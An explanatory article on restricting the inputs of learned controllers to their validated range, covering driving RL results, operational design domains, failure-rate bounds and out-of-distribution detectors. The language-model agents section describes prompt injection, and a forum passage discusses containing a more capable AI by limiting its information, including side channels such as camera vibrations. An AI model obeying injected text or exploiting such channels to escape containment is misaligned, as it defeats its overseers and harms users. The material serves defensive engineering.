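# Restricting AI agent inputs to keep them within their validated operating range

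## What input restriction is and why learned controllers need it

Input restriction makes an automated system safer by controlling which inputs reach it. Engineers test the system under a set of conditions, then keep it mostly within those conditions during use. They might keep driverless taxis off the road in a storm, or use a statistical model to score each camera image before the driving software receives it. Input restriction matters most for systems that learned their behaviour from data, because nobody wrote down the rules these systems follow, and their design gives little indication of how they will act in new situations.

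A robot lawnmower can illustrate the main terms. It is a learned controller if it was trained from data to choose actions (go on, turn, stop) based on its inputs. A system's validated range is the inputs and conditions, with their frequencies, for which there is test evidence that it works. If the mower passed its tests on dry lawns in daylight, with an occasional toy in the grass, then those conditions, in roughly those proportions, are its validated range. An input restriction keeps inputs outside that range from reaching the system or from arising at all. Examples are a rain sensor that sends the mower back to its shed and a low fence around the pond. A lawn under snow is out of distribution, meaning statistically unlike the reference data, whether or not the mower could cope with it. Each turn the mower makes determines what its camera films next, so it works in a closed loop, a setting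 where a system's actions shape its later inputs.

How often each condition occurs matters as much as which conditions occur. For example, the mower might err on 0.1% of clear stretches and 10% of stretches with a toy in the grass. If toys lie on one stretch in a hundred, it errs on about 0.2% of all stretches. In a garden with a toy on every second stretch, it errs on about 5%, even though none of the conditions are new.

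When an input is inside the validated range, the controller can still choose a wrong action, but the test evidence applies and an operator can expect roughly the error rate that the testers measured. Outside the range, the error rate has not been measured and may be higher. As Kang (2022) explains in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, training optimises a model to be right on its training data, and its predictions on other inputs are prone to error. A controller that always takes the action with the best predicted result can make this worse, because among many unfamiliar actions, the one with the best prediction may well be one that the model has overrated.

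### Which inputs arrive, and how much

An operator can limit the distribution of inputs, meaning which ones arrive, as a rule barring bicycles from a motorway does. Distribution is usually measured by probability density, or how common inputs like a given one are in the training or test data. An operator can also limit load, which is how much input arrives at once or accumulates. Signals on some motorway ramps do this by letting cars on one at a time.

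A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed that a high volume of inputs can cause trouble even when a system can handle each one individually. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 dead signals on the Saturday of the outage. But a car sometimes requests a confirmation check before it proceeds. With nearly a third of the city dark, these requests formed a backlog, and some of the delayed replies added to the congestion.

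On a road, load usually changes the distribution too, since more traffic makes short gaps between cars more common.

### A driving policy in heavier traffic

Lin, Xie and Liu (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, measured how denser traffic affects a learned driving controller. They trained it to drive a simulated car on a straight two-lane freeway one kilometre long. Every tenth of a second, the controller received ten numbers, which were the distances and speeds of four neighbouring vehicles and the car's own speed and acceleration. It then chose how hard to accelerate or brake and whether to change lanes. It learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score, with a heavy penalty for a collision. Throughout training, the simulator released 0.14 new vehicles a second, which put about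 11 on each kilometre of road.

The researchers then tested the trained policy (the learned rule that turns inputs into actions) in a more realistic traffic simulation. Each test had 1,000 runs, and a run succeeded if the car finished without a collision. They ran the same tests on a second policy, trained at the same rate of 0.14 but among drivers whose behaviour varied at random.

| Vehicles released per second in the test | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
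|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on uniform traffic | 98.9% | 93.9% | 66.5% |
| Policy trained on randomised traffic | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

For the first policy, the share of failed runs rose thirtyfold, from 1.1% to 33.5%, while the release rate rose by less than half. Most of the increase in failures came in the last small step, so a tester who had stopped at 0.18 would have recorded a moderate decline in performance and had no warning of the drop just beyond it. An operator who kept this car to its training density would still have had about eleven collisions in every thousand runs.

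The second policy drove the same dense traffic almost without fault, so the difficulty of dense traffic doesn't explain the falling numbers. Other experiments don't separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained policies among 20 simulated vehicles and then tested them among 40, and the best of them fell from 57% success to 33%. Unfamiliarity, difficulty, or both could have caused the drop. On an empty road, which also differed from the training condition, the same method's success rose to 70%, which shows that an out-of-distribution input can be easy.

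How far success rates fall also depends heavily on the method. *DiDrive* (2026) compared seven ways of training a driving policy as simulated traffic went from simple to complex. One method's success rate fell from 81% to 35%, while the best method's fell from 89% to 81%. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) found no effect of traffic density on the success rate of a controller with built-in safety constraints. Leaving the trained range therefore does not always cause failure, but an operator can't know whether it will until the controller has been tested.

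### Broader training as the alternative

The second row of the table supports the main argument against restriction, which is that a car can be trained to drive in heavy traffic instead of being kept out of it. Lin and colleagues did this by varying the other drivers. Each new vehicle drew its own values for seven settings, including top speed, the time gap it kept to the car ahead, and the smallest gap it would accept when changing lanes. They never varied the traffic density, but practice with a wider mix of drivers still helped at a density that the training had not included, which could not have been assumed in advance.

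Training on randomised traffic can reduce performance in uniform traffic. In a second task, merging from a ramp, the policy trained this way succeeded in 91.6% of runs in uniform traffic, compared with 98.5% for the narrowly trained policy. The benefit of randomised training was also smaller in this task, since the narrow policy's success rate in realistic traffic fell only from 95.9% to 91.9% as density rose. If the merging car will only ever meet uniform traffic, narrow training with input restriction is the better choice.

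Training a controller for longer does not by itself expose it to a wider range of situations. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) studied driving policies that learn by self-play, where copies of one policy drive all the cars. A policy hardly ever caused a collision among its own copies. Its collision rate was about ten times as high among cars driven by a standard rule-based traffic model, and this gap did not steadily narrow over 100 billion training steps. The researchers say that more varied training does narrow it. They cite GigaFlow, a self-play system that gives its simulated drivers many different driving styles, and which needed ten days and 1.6 billion simulated kilometres.

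Broader training widens the range, but someone still has to find its limits. The 99.9% figure is meaningful at a rate of 0.20 because Lin and colleagues tested at that rate. They did not report a test at 0.30, so an operator expecting traffic at that rate would again be using the controller outside its tested range.

### Where the idea comes from

Input restriction is most developed in automated driving, where engineers write an operational design domain (ODD), a statement of the conditions under which a system is meant to operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, lists weather, place, time of day and traffic as typical conditions. It takes its definition from SAE J3016, a 2018 industry standard. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the stated conditions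 may have to restrict them further.

Regulators have also addressed operating conditions for automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lets an automated parking system switch on only after current conditions have been checked against the system's operational design domain (ODD). In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as reported in UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft had required manufacturers to include other road users and traffic context in their description of the ODD, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so traffic load counts as an operating condition too.

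Waymo's response to flooding shows how input restriction works in practice. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down, and carried on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo had no final fix, so that same day it used weather controls and map changes to remove the risky conditions from the cars' approved scope of operation. This interim measure could work only if it was triggered in time. In May, a Waymo car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, as CBS News reported in *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. By November, the company was suspending service ahead of forecast storms in the San Francisco Bay Area. It was also still testing its cars in snow, two months after launching in Denver,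 the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

Research on learning-based control arrived at a similar idea. An ODD lists conditions that a person can name, whereas Kang proposes using the training data itself as the constraint. A tool called a Lyapunov density model is meant to keep the controller where the data's probability density is high throughout a run, not just at the next step.

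Writers on internet forums about AI safety have proposed similar input restrictions for AI systems in general. In one proposal, the designer trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it, on the model's own training data. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly, so if the error passes a threshold, a gate withholds the input from the model and a simpler, trusted system takes over. For example, a factory robot might open an emergency exit while going after a part it dropped. Daylight and open sky look nothing like a factory floor, so the robot would come to a controlled stop. To limit load, the proposal also divides work into small subtasks and erases the input after each one so that inputs don't accumulate.

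A critic replied that a different visitor to the factory, a new machine running its own AI, might look ordinary enough to pass the gate even though the robot never learned how to behave around it. This seems right, since the operator needs to know whether training taught the robot the right action, and the gate checks only for resemblance to the training data. The self-play experiments suggest that the problem is a practical one, because a car that drives by unfamiliar rules can look normal at every moment.

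Another forum proposal limits inputs for a different purpose, to contain an AI more capable than its keepers. It relies on a result in control theory that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could without observing the system. An AI that learns little about its surroundings would then have little power over them, however intelligent it was. Sceptics replied that a few bits can give access to many more, as when a short password unlocks a long message. The proposers answered that the password is useless unless the AI can also read the message, which the keepers can withhold. This assumes that the keepers control every route by which information could reach the AI, which is a lot to assume. The proposers concede that a single low-resolution camera might pick up the vibrations of nearby voices. Limiting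 how much information the AI receives also doesn't ensure that the information is familiar, so it gives no assurance that the AI will act well on it.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading their results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such agents as planning, retrieving information, invoking tools and adapting their behaviour over time. They fit the definition of a learned controller, and text reaches them through four input channels:

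- users, who type requests;
- tools and documents, such as web pages, files and search results;
- other agents, which send messages and hand over tasks;
- the agent's own history, meaning its earlier output and whatever else has built up during the task.

All four are harder to limit than a sensor reading. The car on the simulated freeway received ten numbers with known units, and an engineer can state a range for each and count how often each value appeared in testing. Text has no fixed length or natural scale, and its rarity is a poor guide to whether the agent should act on it. A request full of spelling mistakes may be routine, while a fluent, ordinary sentence may be out of scope, meaning outside the task the agent was deployed to do.

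Text can also carry instructions, whereas a faulty distance sensor only gives a car a wrong number. A web page can contain a sentence that the agent wrongly treats as an order, which is known as prompt injection. The person who wrote it may have worded it to get past whatever check is in place, a risk that bad weather does not pose to a car. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) calls the attack surface of general web browsing unbounded and recommends confining an agent to a list of approved sites.

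Limiting an agent to a list of approved inputs weakens the reason for using one. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds that language-model agents are well suited to open-ended inputs, while conventional rule-based control is more efficient and reliable for simple tasks with a few recurring scenarios. If an operator narrows the inputs far enough, the remaining task may not need an agent.

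Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that evaluating the safety of general-purpose models is intractable without a defined operating envelope, because they have too many possible applications. She proposed adopting the operational design domain (ODD) used in driving. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) attempts to define an ODD for one industry. It lists 52 candidate uses, calls the list preliminary, and treats the domain as an open set. Where several agents work together, it includes the messages between them in the domain.

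The agent's own history is a hard input to restrict because the agent writes much of it. This makes a closed loop, as in driving, but a car that brakes too late gets new distance readings a tenth of a second later. An agent's early mistake can stay in the text it reads at every later step, and that text keeps getting longer.

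## Writing down the validated range and what tests within it prove

Before an operator can hold a controller to its validated range, someone has to write that range down in a form others can check. An operational design domain (ODD) does this by listing parameters, such as a car's speed or an aircraft's altitude, with the values each may take, and by specifying the relations between them. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car whose tightest possible turn depends on its speed. A speed and a turning radius can each be in range even though the combination is impossible or untested.

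ISO 34503 is an international standard for writing an ODD for road vehicles. According to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, it sorts conditions into a hierarchy (road types, junctions, weather, lighting, other traffic) and provides for statements that include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only when another condition holds. It also calls for objective boundaries, so "light rain" would need a rainfall figure. The industry body ASAM publishes OpenODD, a standard for writing such statements in files that software can read.

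Collision avoidance between aircraft is a small enough problem to write out in full. VerticalCAS is a system under development that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, describe its ODD with five parameters:

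- the intruder's relative altitude, within 1,500 feet above or below;
- the aircraft's own vertical speed, up to 3,200 feet a minute either way;
- the intruder's vertical speed, with the same limits;
- the time until the two are closest, from 0 to 60 seconds;
- the previous advice, which has nine possible values.

One relation links altitude to time. The researchers count a vertical gap under 100 feet as a near collision, and an aircraft at full vertical speed closes about 53 feet a second. If the intruder flies level, the largest gap that can still become a near collision in τ seconds is

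h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 τ) feet.

With ten seconds left, an intruder more than about 633 feet above or below can't become a threat. With about 26 seconds or more left, an intruder anywhere in the altitude range could. This is an easy case because the relation comes from physics.

### Tables, hulls and one-class models

An expert can often fill in the ranges from experience. The relations are harder to define, and Christensen and colleagues call some of them, such as those that depend on the weather, almost impossible to define in advance. The alternative is to derive the region from data. Chemical engineers face the same problem when they search a trained model for the best operating conditions, because the search can drift to inputs where the model is wrong. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos, 2022) lists three ways to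 keep the search near the training data: a convex hull, a one-class classifier, or a penalty that grows with distance from the data.

A convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every data point, like an elastic band stretched around pins on a board. It is easy to compute in a few dimensions and easy to check, but it also includes the gaps between data points. If a car passed its tests at low speed on ice and at high speed on dry tarmac, the hull includes medium speed on slush, which nobody tested. One of the German researchers' synthetic examples has data in two discs of radius 1.5 whose centres are about 7.1 apart. Half the hull's area contains no data.

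A one-class model learns a boundary from examples of acceptable inputs only. The boundary can curve and exclude holes in the data. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) proposes first checking the training data for separate clusters or holes and, if there are any, fitting a one-class support vector machine.

Christensen and colleagues compared several such models on regions whose true shape they knew, using 1,000 samples from each region. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, which measure how well a method ranks points inside the region above points outside it. A perfect score is 1. The last row is their own method.

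| Method | Ring | Two discs | Banana shape | Five-dimensional region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Kernel-based ODD | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |

Choosing a one-class model doesn't guarantee a good fit, since the support vector machine was close to perfect on two discs but hardly better than the hull on the banana. The Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds, beat the researchers' own method on every shape. They argue for their kernel-based ODD because the same data give the same region in whatever order they arrive, and because an engineer can force the region to leave out samples known to be bad. A certifying authority may well care more about those properties than about small differences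 in score.

### Building the range from data

The method comes from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The engineer first sets aside some of the recorded in-range conditions at random, for use at the end, and removes duplicates from the rest. Each remaining record, called an anchor, gets a kernel, which is a bump with height 1 at the anchor that falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − aᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²)

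Here aᵢₖ is the value of parameter k at anchor i, and wᵢₖ is the width of the bump in that direction. The widths come from the data. Where anchors are close together, a bump can be as wide as √(ln N) times the typical distance between neighbours (about 2.6 times for N = 1,000 anchors), which is enough to bridge the gaps. An isolated anchor gets a much narrower bump, so a single stray record adds little of the space around it to the range.

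The bumps then combine into one score, the affinity:

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

If two anchors each contribute 0.5 at some point, the affinity there is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and a third raises it to 0.875. An input belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold ζ. If the engineer also has records known to lie outside the ODD, the algorithm finds the one with the highest affinity and shrinks the bump that contributes most to it, repeating this until every such record scores below a set limit. This gives protection only at the recorded points, so a dangerous region that nobody sampled can remain in the ODD.

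The threshold ζ depends on how many false rejections the operator will accept. A false rejection occurs when the rule rejects an input that is inside the range. Suppose the operator accepts a false rejection rate of 1% and the engineer has set aside 999 records. The engineer scores these records and sets ζ to the tenth-lowest score. A new record drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of scoring below ζ is at most 10 in 1,000. In general, for an accepted rate ε and n held-out records, ζ is the k-th lowest score, where k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋. In the synthetic trials, setting ε to 1% produced false rejection rates between 0.63% and 1.10%.

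The budget does not limit misses, which are out-of-range inputs that the rule accepts. It also depends on new inputs following the same distribution as the held-out ones. If the traffic changes, the false rejection rate can change too.

Christensen and colleagues used the vertical and horizontal halves of an aircraft collision avoidance system as a realistic case. Earlier work had defined the range of each parameter, so they could compare the region they built with a known one. They used a million sample points for each half, some spread over a slightly enlarged version of the known range and others scattered near the anchors.

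| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Threshold for a 10% false rejection budget | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Accepted points that were inside the known range | over 99% | over 99% |
| The same share if the rule accepted every point | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Points inside the known range that the rule accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The rule almost never accepted a point outside the known range, but it rejected about 41% of the valid points in one case and 54% in the other. That is compatible with a 10% budget, because the budget applies to flights like the recorded ones, and the recorded flights never entered large parts of the permitted range. An operator who wants to fly everywhere the specification allows will find the rule too strict, but one who wants evidence behind every accepted input will probably think it right.

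A convex hull can include out-of-range inputs, as it did with the same data. The researchers declared one block of encounters out of range, those with less than 300 feet of vertical separation and at most eight seconds to go. A convex hull of the remaining data wrongly accepted 54.7% of held-out points from that block. The kernel-based ODD accepted 4.2% of them, and only 0.55% after the researchers gave it the block's recorded points as samples to exclude.

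The main limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that their region follows where the data are dense, and dense data can include dangerous conditions. If pilots often flew a risky approach, the ODD includes it. The method also removes duplicates before it places the bumps, so a condition recorded ten thousand times shapes the region no more than one recorded once. The region therefore doesn't show how often each condition occurred, which a validated range must also include.

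### Covering the range and weighting it

In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data both to cover the whole ODD and to represent it, and a test set can do one without the other.

To measure coverage, Stefani and colleagues divided each VerticalCAS parameter into bins, which gave 55,296,000 combinations. Merging all values of the previous advice into one bin, and all values of the intruder's vertical speed into another, reduced this to 192,000. The altitude relation above, and a second rule that excludes aircraft already moving apart, reduced it further to 76,416. The researchers then checked 1.97 million states recorded in earlier simulations, which fell into only 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.62%. Nobody had collected those states for coverage, so the figure is weak evidence about VerticalCAS itself, but it shows that a large data set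 can be concentrated in a small fraction of the possible combinations.

Even full coverage would be weak evidence. A bin counts as covered once one state in it is recorded, and the researchers say this shows only that testing reached the bin, not that the system behaved correctly there. At 95% confidence, a single passed test rules out only failure rates above 95%. Merging bins weakens the evidence further. The controller reads the previous advice as an input, so it can respond differently to two states that share a bin, and a tester may have tried only one of them.

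A representative test set contains inputs in the same proportions as the system will meet in use. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures reports 94% accuracy, while another with the numbers swapped reports 86%. Both testers covered both animals and measured correctly, but a customer in Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, would see 90.7%.

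Wiesbrock proposes dividing the ODD into classes and assigning each the probability that it occurs. Engineers then draw test cases in those proportions, or reweight the results they already have. A large domain has too many combinations of conditions to list a probability for each, so the engineer specifies how common each condition is on its own and adds the main dependencies (warmer in summer, fewer tight curves on high-speed railway lines), and an algorithm fills in the rest. Engineers should keep dividing until the controller is about equally likely to fail on any member of a class. Wiesbrock concedes that refining the classes systematically to that point is hardly possible with realistic resources, though in his group's experiments even rough proportions worked much better than a selection that ignored them.

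### From the test failure rate to the deployment failure rate

Deployment never matches the test proportions exactly. A short derivation shows how much a mismatch can cost. Let f(x) be the probability that the controller fails on input x. Let p(x) be the density of inputs in testing and q(x) the density of the inputs that the restriction accepts in deployment. The two failure rates are

F_test = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx and F_deploy = ∫ f(x) q(x) dx.

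Now suppose that no input is more than B times as common in deployment as in testing, so q(x) ≤ B·p(x) for every x. Then

F_deploy ≤ ∫ f(x) · B · p(x) dx = B · F_test.

We can make this argument without knowing how the controller works, but it assumes that f is the same in both places. That assumption fails if something outside x has changed, such as tyre wear that no sensor reports.

Suppose the controller passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were r, the chance of passing them all would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at r ≈ 0.1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. With B = 5, the deployment failure rate is then at most about 0.5%.

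p(x) is zero for inputs the testers never tried. If any such inputs arrive, no finite B exists and the tests give no bound. Rejecting them is the first step towards a finite B. Filtering also changes the proportions of the remaining inputs. If a filter rejects half of all traffic, the share of each input it accepts doubles. B therefore has to describe the accepted inputs.

The bound can be far above the real error, because it allows for the worst case, in which every failure is in the class whose share grew by the largest factor. In Wiesbrock's example, the first tester's set was 10% dogs and real use is 42.9% dogs, so B is 4.29. The measured error of 6% then gives a bound of about 26%, but the real error is 9.3%. A tester who knows the results for each class can reweight them to get the exact figure. The bound is for a tester who doesn't know which classes the failures are in, as is always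 the case after a test without failures.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) derives the same factor for nuclear protection systems, which must shut down a reactor in any of several kinds of emergency. Its example has 3,000 failure-free tests over five kinds of emergency, with only six tests on the rarest. If each kind is as common in use as in the tests, the bound is 0.1%. If the rarest kind grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, B is 51 and the bound rises to about 5%. An exact calculation gives 4%, because six failure-free tests are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39% on that kind, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%.

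A tester who anticipates the shift can limit its effect with a modest number of extra tests. With 300 extra tests of the rare kind, the bound after the same shift is 0.22%. With 300 extra tests of every kind, which increase the original total by half, the 0.1% bound still holds after any shift in which no kind gains more than ten percentage points. A tester who knows only that no kind will exceed 10% of use needs about 300 tests of each kind without a failure. For 50 kinds, that is 15,000 tests, five times as many as when the proportions are known.

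Independent tests are easier to run on a reactor's protection system than on a driving controller. Testers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies on the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station to support a claim of one failure in a thousand. Such a system normally resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state. A driving controller doesn't reset between camera frames, so 3,000 frames at thirty frames a second are a single 100-second drive. For a controller in a closed loop, a test should be close to a whole run, and 3,000 runs take much longer to collect than 3,000 frames.

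### Why a minimum density is not enough

Accepting an input only if its test density p(x) is above some minimum keeps out unfamiliar inputs, but does not by itself put a useful limit on the failure rate.

Suppose testing involved 1,000 kinds of input, all equally common, and the controller always fails on one of them. Its test failure rate is 0.1%, and 3,000 random tests would have about a 5% chance of missing the fault. All the kinds are equally familiar, so any minimum familiarity that lets in the other 999 also lets in the one that causes failures. If every input in deployment is of that kind, the filter accepts them all and the controller always fails. B is 1,000, and the bound is 100%.

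This can happen by accident. A delivery robot might have trouble with one rare type of door and then be put to work in a building that has only that type. An attacker can also cause it deliberately, by trying inputs until one fails and then sending that input repeatedly.

The operator also needs a ceiling on how common each kind of input may become. If every accepted input has p(x) ≥ t and the operator keeps q(x) ≤ M, then q(x)/p(x) can't exceed M/t, so B is at most M/t. For example, if the operator accepts only kinds that made up at least 1% of the tests and lets none of them exceed 5% of accepted use, then B ≤ 5, the value in the example above. The drawback is that the operator must sometimes refuse a familiar input because it has already accepted too many of that kind.

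The ceiling also depends on how finely the operator sorts inputs into kinds. If all dog pictures count as one kind, an attacker can fill the whole dog quota with copies of the one picture that fails. Coarse kinds with roughly even failure rates may be good enough for ordinary changes in traffic, but they are not good enough against someone searching for the worst input of each kind.

Estimating B from deployment data may not avoid these problems. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) notes that the true density ratio is usually unknown and that corrections based on an estimate can be fragile, even when the shift seems minor. Counting how often each class appears is less ambitious but more reliable. Manufacturers may have to collect much of the data anyway, since the draft UN driving rules, as Sidley described them, require processes for monitoring vehicles in service and investigating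 safety-relevant events.

### A stunt manoeuvre tested outside its training conditions

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) showed that a success rate can be a poor guide to performance in conditions that its tests left out. The paper's controller, G-Maneuver, performs a J-turn, in which the car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees, and drives off forwards in the same direction of travel. It follows the method of *ManeuverGPT Agentic Control for Safe Autonomous Stunt Maneuvers* (2025), in which language-model agents revise the sequence of commands after each simulated attempt. The reported success rate was 90.11%, where success meant ending within 10 degrees of a full reversal. All of those attempts took place on dry asphalt from a single starting condition.

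The new tests consisted of 1,152 simulated trials, one for each combination of four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the start, four reverse speeds at which the spin begins, three angles at which it ends, day or night, and three lengths of driving afterwards. The researchers also required the car to be barely rotating or sliding throughout the last half second before the controller hands back control.

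Only 195 trials (16.9%) passed. The researchers kept the original 10-degree tolerance, so the effects of the two causes of the drop can be measured separately. By that standard alone, 215 trials (18.7%) succeeded. The change in conditions therefore accounts for about 71 percentage points of the drop, and the added requirement for less than two.

However, the "conditions" here include both circumstances the car might meet (weather and waiting time) and the controller's own settings (reverse speed and angle). Training had tuned those settings, and the researchers varied them to see how much error the manoeuvre tolerates. They ran 96 trials for each of twelve combinations of settings. Six combinations failed every trial, and the best passed 54, or 56%. Every trial failed when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, probably because the car was still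 settling on its suspension. Without those starts, the best combination passed 54 of 72 trials, or 75%. For a well-set controller, simply waiting until the car is steady would therefore prevent many of the failures.

The 16.9% figure also doesn't predict how often the car would fail in use, because the grid has as many trials in fog as in clear weather, which doesn't match real roads. The fog result (4.9% passed) is unclear because the car was already rolling when the manoeuvre began in those trials. The study establishes that the 90.11% figure had no bearing on these conditions, since the tests behind it included none of them.

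The results also depended on how success was defined. The simulator's built-in score measured the car's heading over the whole run, including the driving after the manoeuvre, and allowed an error of 25 degrees. The combination of settings that scored best, with 54.2% success, never passed the stricter test, because the controller finished before the car had completed the turn and the car drifted the rest of the way. An operator who based the validated range on the looser score would have centred it on settings that don't work.

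The researchers also made two J-turns with a real car, at about 6 metres a second, where the simulation predicted that the manoeuvre could succeed. The car turned through 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, both within tolerance. At 95% confidence, two successes rule out only failure rates above about 78%. Comparing the real and simulated turns also showed that the simulator's sideways forces were about ten times what tyres can produce on asphalt.

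## Checking whether an input lies inside the range

A written range only helps during use if a detector compares each new input with it. A detector is a rule or model that scores an input and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest detectors compare a few sensor readings with the limits in an ODD. Others learn from data what familiar inputs look like, because nobody can write down limits for the pixels of a camera image or the words of a request.

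### Rules compiled from an ODD

Torens, Gupta and colleagues generated such rules automatically in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*. One of their test cases was a drone that uses a camera and a model to detect people on a landing pad. The model's training images came from heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second, and pitch and roll within 10 degrees of level. People would appear too small for the model above that height range and too large below it. An engineer enters these limits in a modelling tool, and a script turns each one into a trigger, a condition that raises an alarm when a reading meets it. The engineer can add warning bounds, here at 25 and 45 metres, so that the alarm comes before the drone leaves its range.

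Some of the work remained manual. The ODD gave the drone's height in metres above the ground, but the drone's log recorded it in millimetres above sea level, so someone had to match the names, convert the units and allow for the site's elevation. An error at this step would make the check wrong even if the ODD was right.

Rules are easy to inspect and certify, but they need a sensor for every condition. A vehicle may be unable to tell cobblestones from concrete, even if its ODD excludes cobblestones. Engineers can sometimes define a condition using quantities that sensors measure, such as defining light rain by droplet size and rainfall rate. Cloud cover and urban surroundings are harder to define this way. If a sensor is missing or fails, the system can't establish that it is inside the ODD. Torens and colleagues conclude that the system then can't safely use the learned component.

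### Scores learned from data

The simplest learned score is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the input x. The error should be large for inputs unlike the training data, but training doesn't guarantee this. For example, a plain grey image has so little detail that the autoencoder may reconstruct it almost perfectly, even if the controller was never trained on one.

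A density model estimates p(x), the probability density of the input, and the detector rejects inputs where p(x) is low. One common type, the normalizing flow, learns an invertible function f that turns the training data into a simple bell-shaped cloud. The density of an input is then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term measures how close f(x) lies to the middle of the cloud. The second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

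The Mahalanobis distance is a cheaper measure that needs only the average μ of the training data and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each value varies and which values rise and fall together:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Suppose z has two parts, a car's speed and its gap to the car ahead, each scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the training data, the two usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. A car whose speed and gap are both one standard deviation above average has d ≈ 1.0. If its gap is instead one standard deviation shorter than average, d ≈ 4.5. Separate limits on speed and gap would accept both cars, but a limit on the Mahalanobis distance can reject only the one that is following too closely.

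For images and text, z is usually a list of internal values, or features, that a neural network computes from the input. If the network sorts inputs into classes, the detector can measure the distance from z to the centre of each class and use the smallest.

### Scores for text

A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities over a text of T tokens:

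perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Because perplexity is an average, a short strange passage in a long text may barely raise it. If 990 tokens have a perplexity of 10 and ten more have a perplexity of 1,000, the perplexity of the whole text is only about 10.5.

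Perplexity also rises with spelling mistakes and rare names, which have little to do with whether a request is in scope. A likelihood ratio can remove much of this effect. It compares two models, a general one and a copy with further training on in-scope text:

score(x) = log p_scope(x) − log p_general(x).

A misspelt word is improbable under both models, so its effect largely cancels, leaving mostly the difference made by the extra training. Other detectors use the model's internal features instead of its output probabilities, and check them for a signature of in-scope text.

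### Setting the threshold

Operators usually have many examples of in-range inputs and few of out-of-range ones, so they set the threshold according to the rate of false rejections they can tolerate, as Christensen and colleagues did for their kernel-based operational design domain (ODD). The share of out-of-range inputs that the check misses remains unknown, because it depends on which ones the agent receives.

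Even a low false rejection rate can produce mostly false alarms when few inputs lie outside the range. Suppose 0.5% of 100,000 inputs lie outside it, and a detector catches 95% of these but wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. The detector would correctly reject 475 inputs and wrongly reject 4,975.

| | Outside the range | Inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 500 | 99,500 |
| Rejected | 475 | 4,975 |
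| Accepted | 25 | 94,525 |

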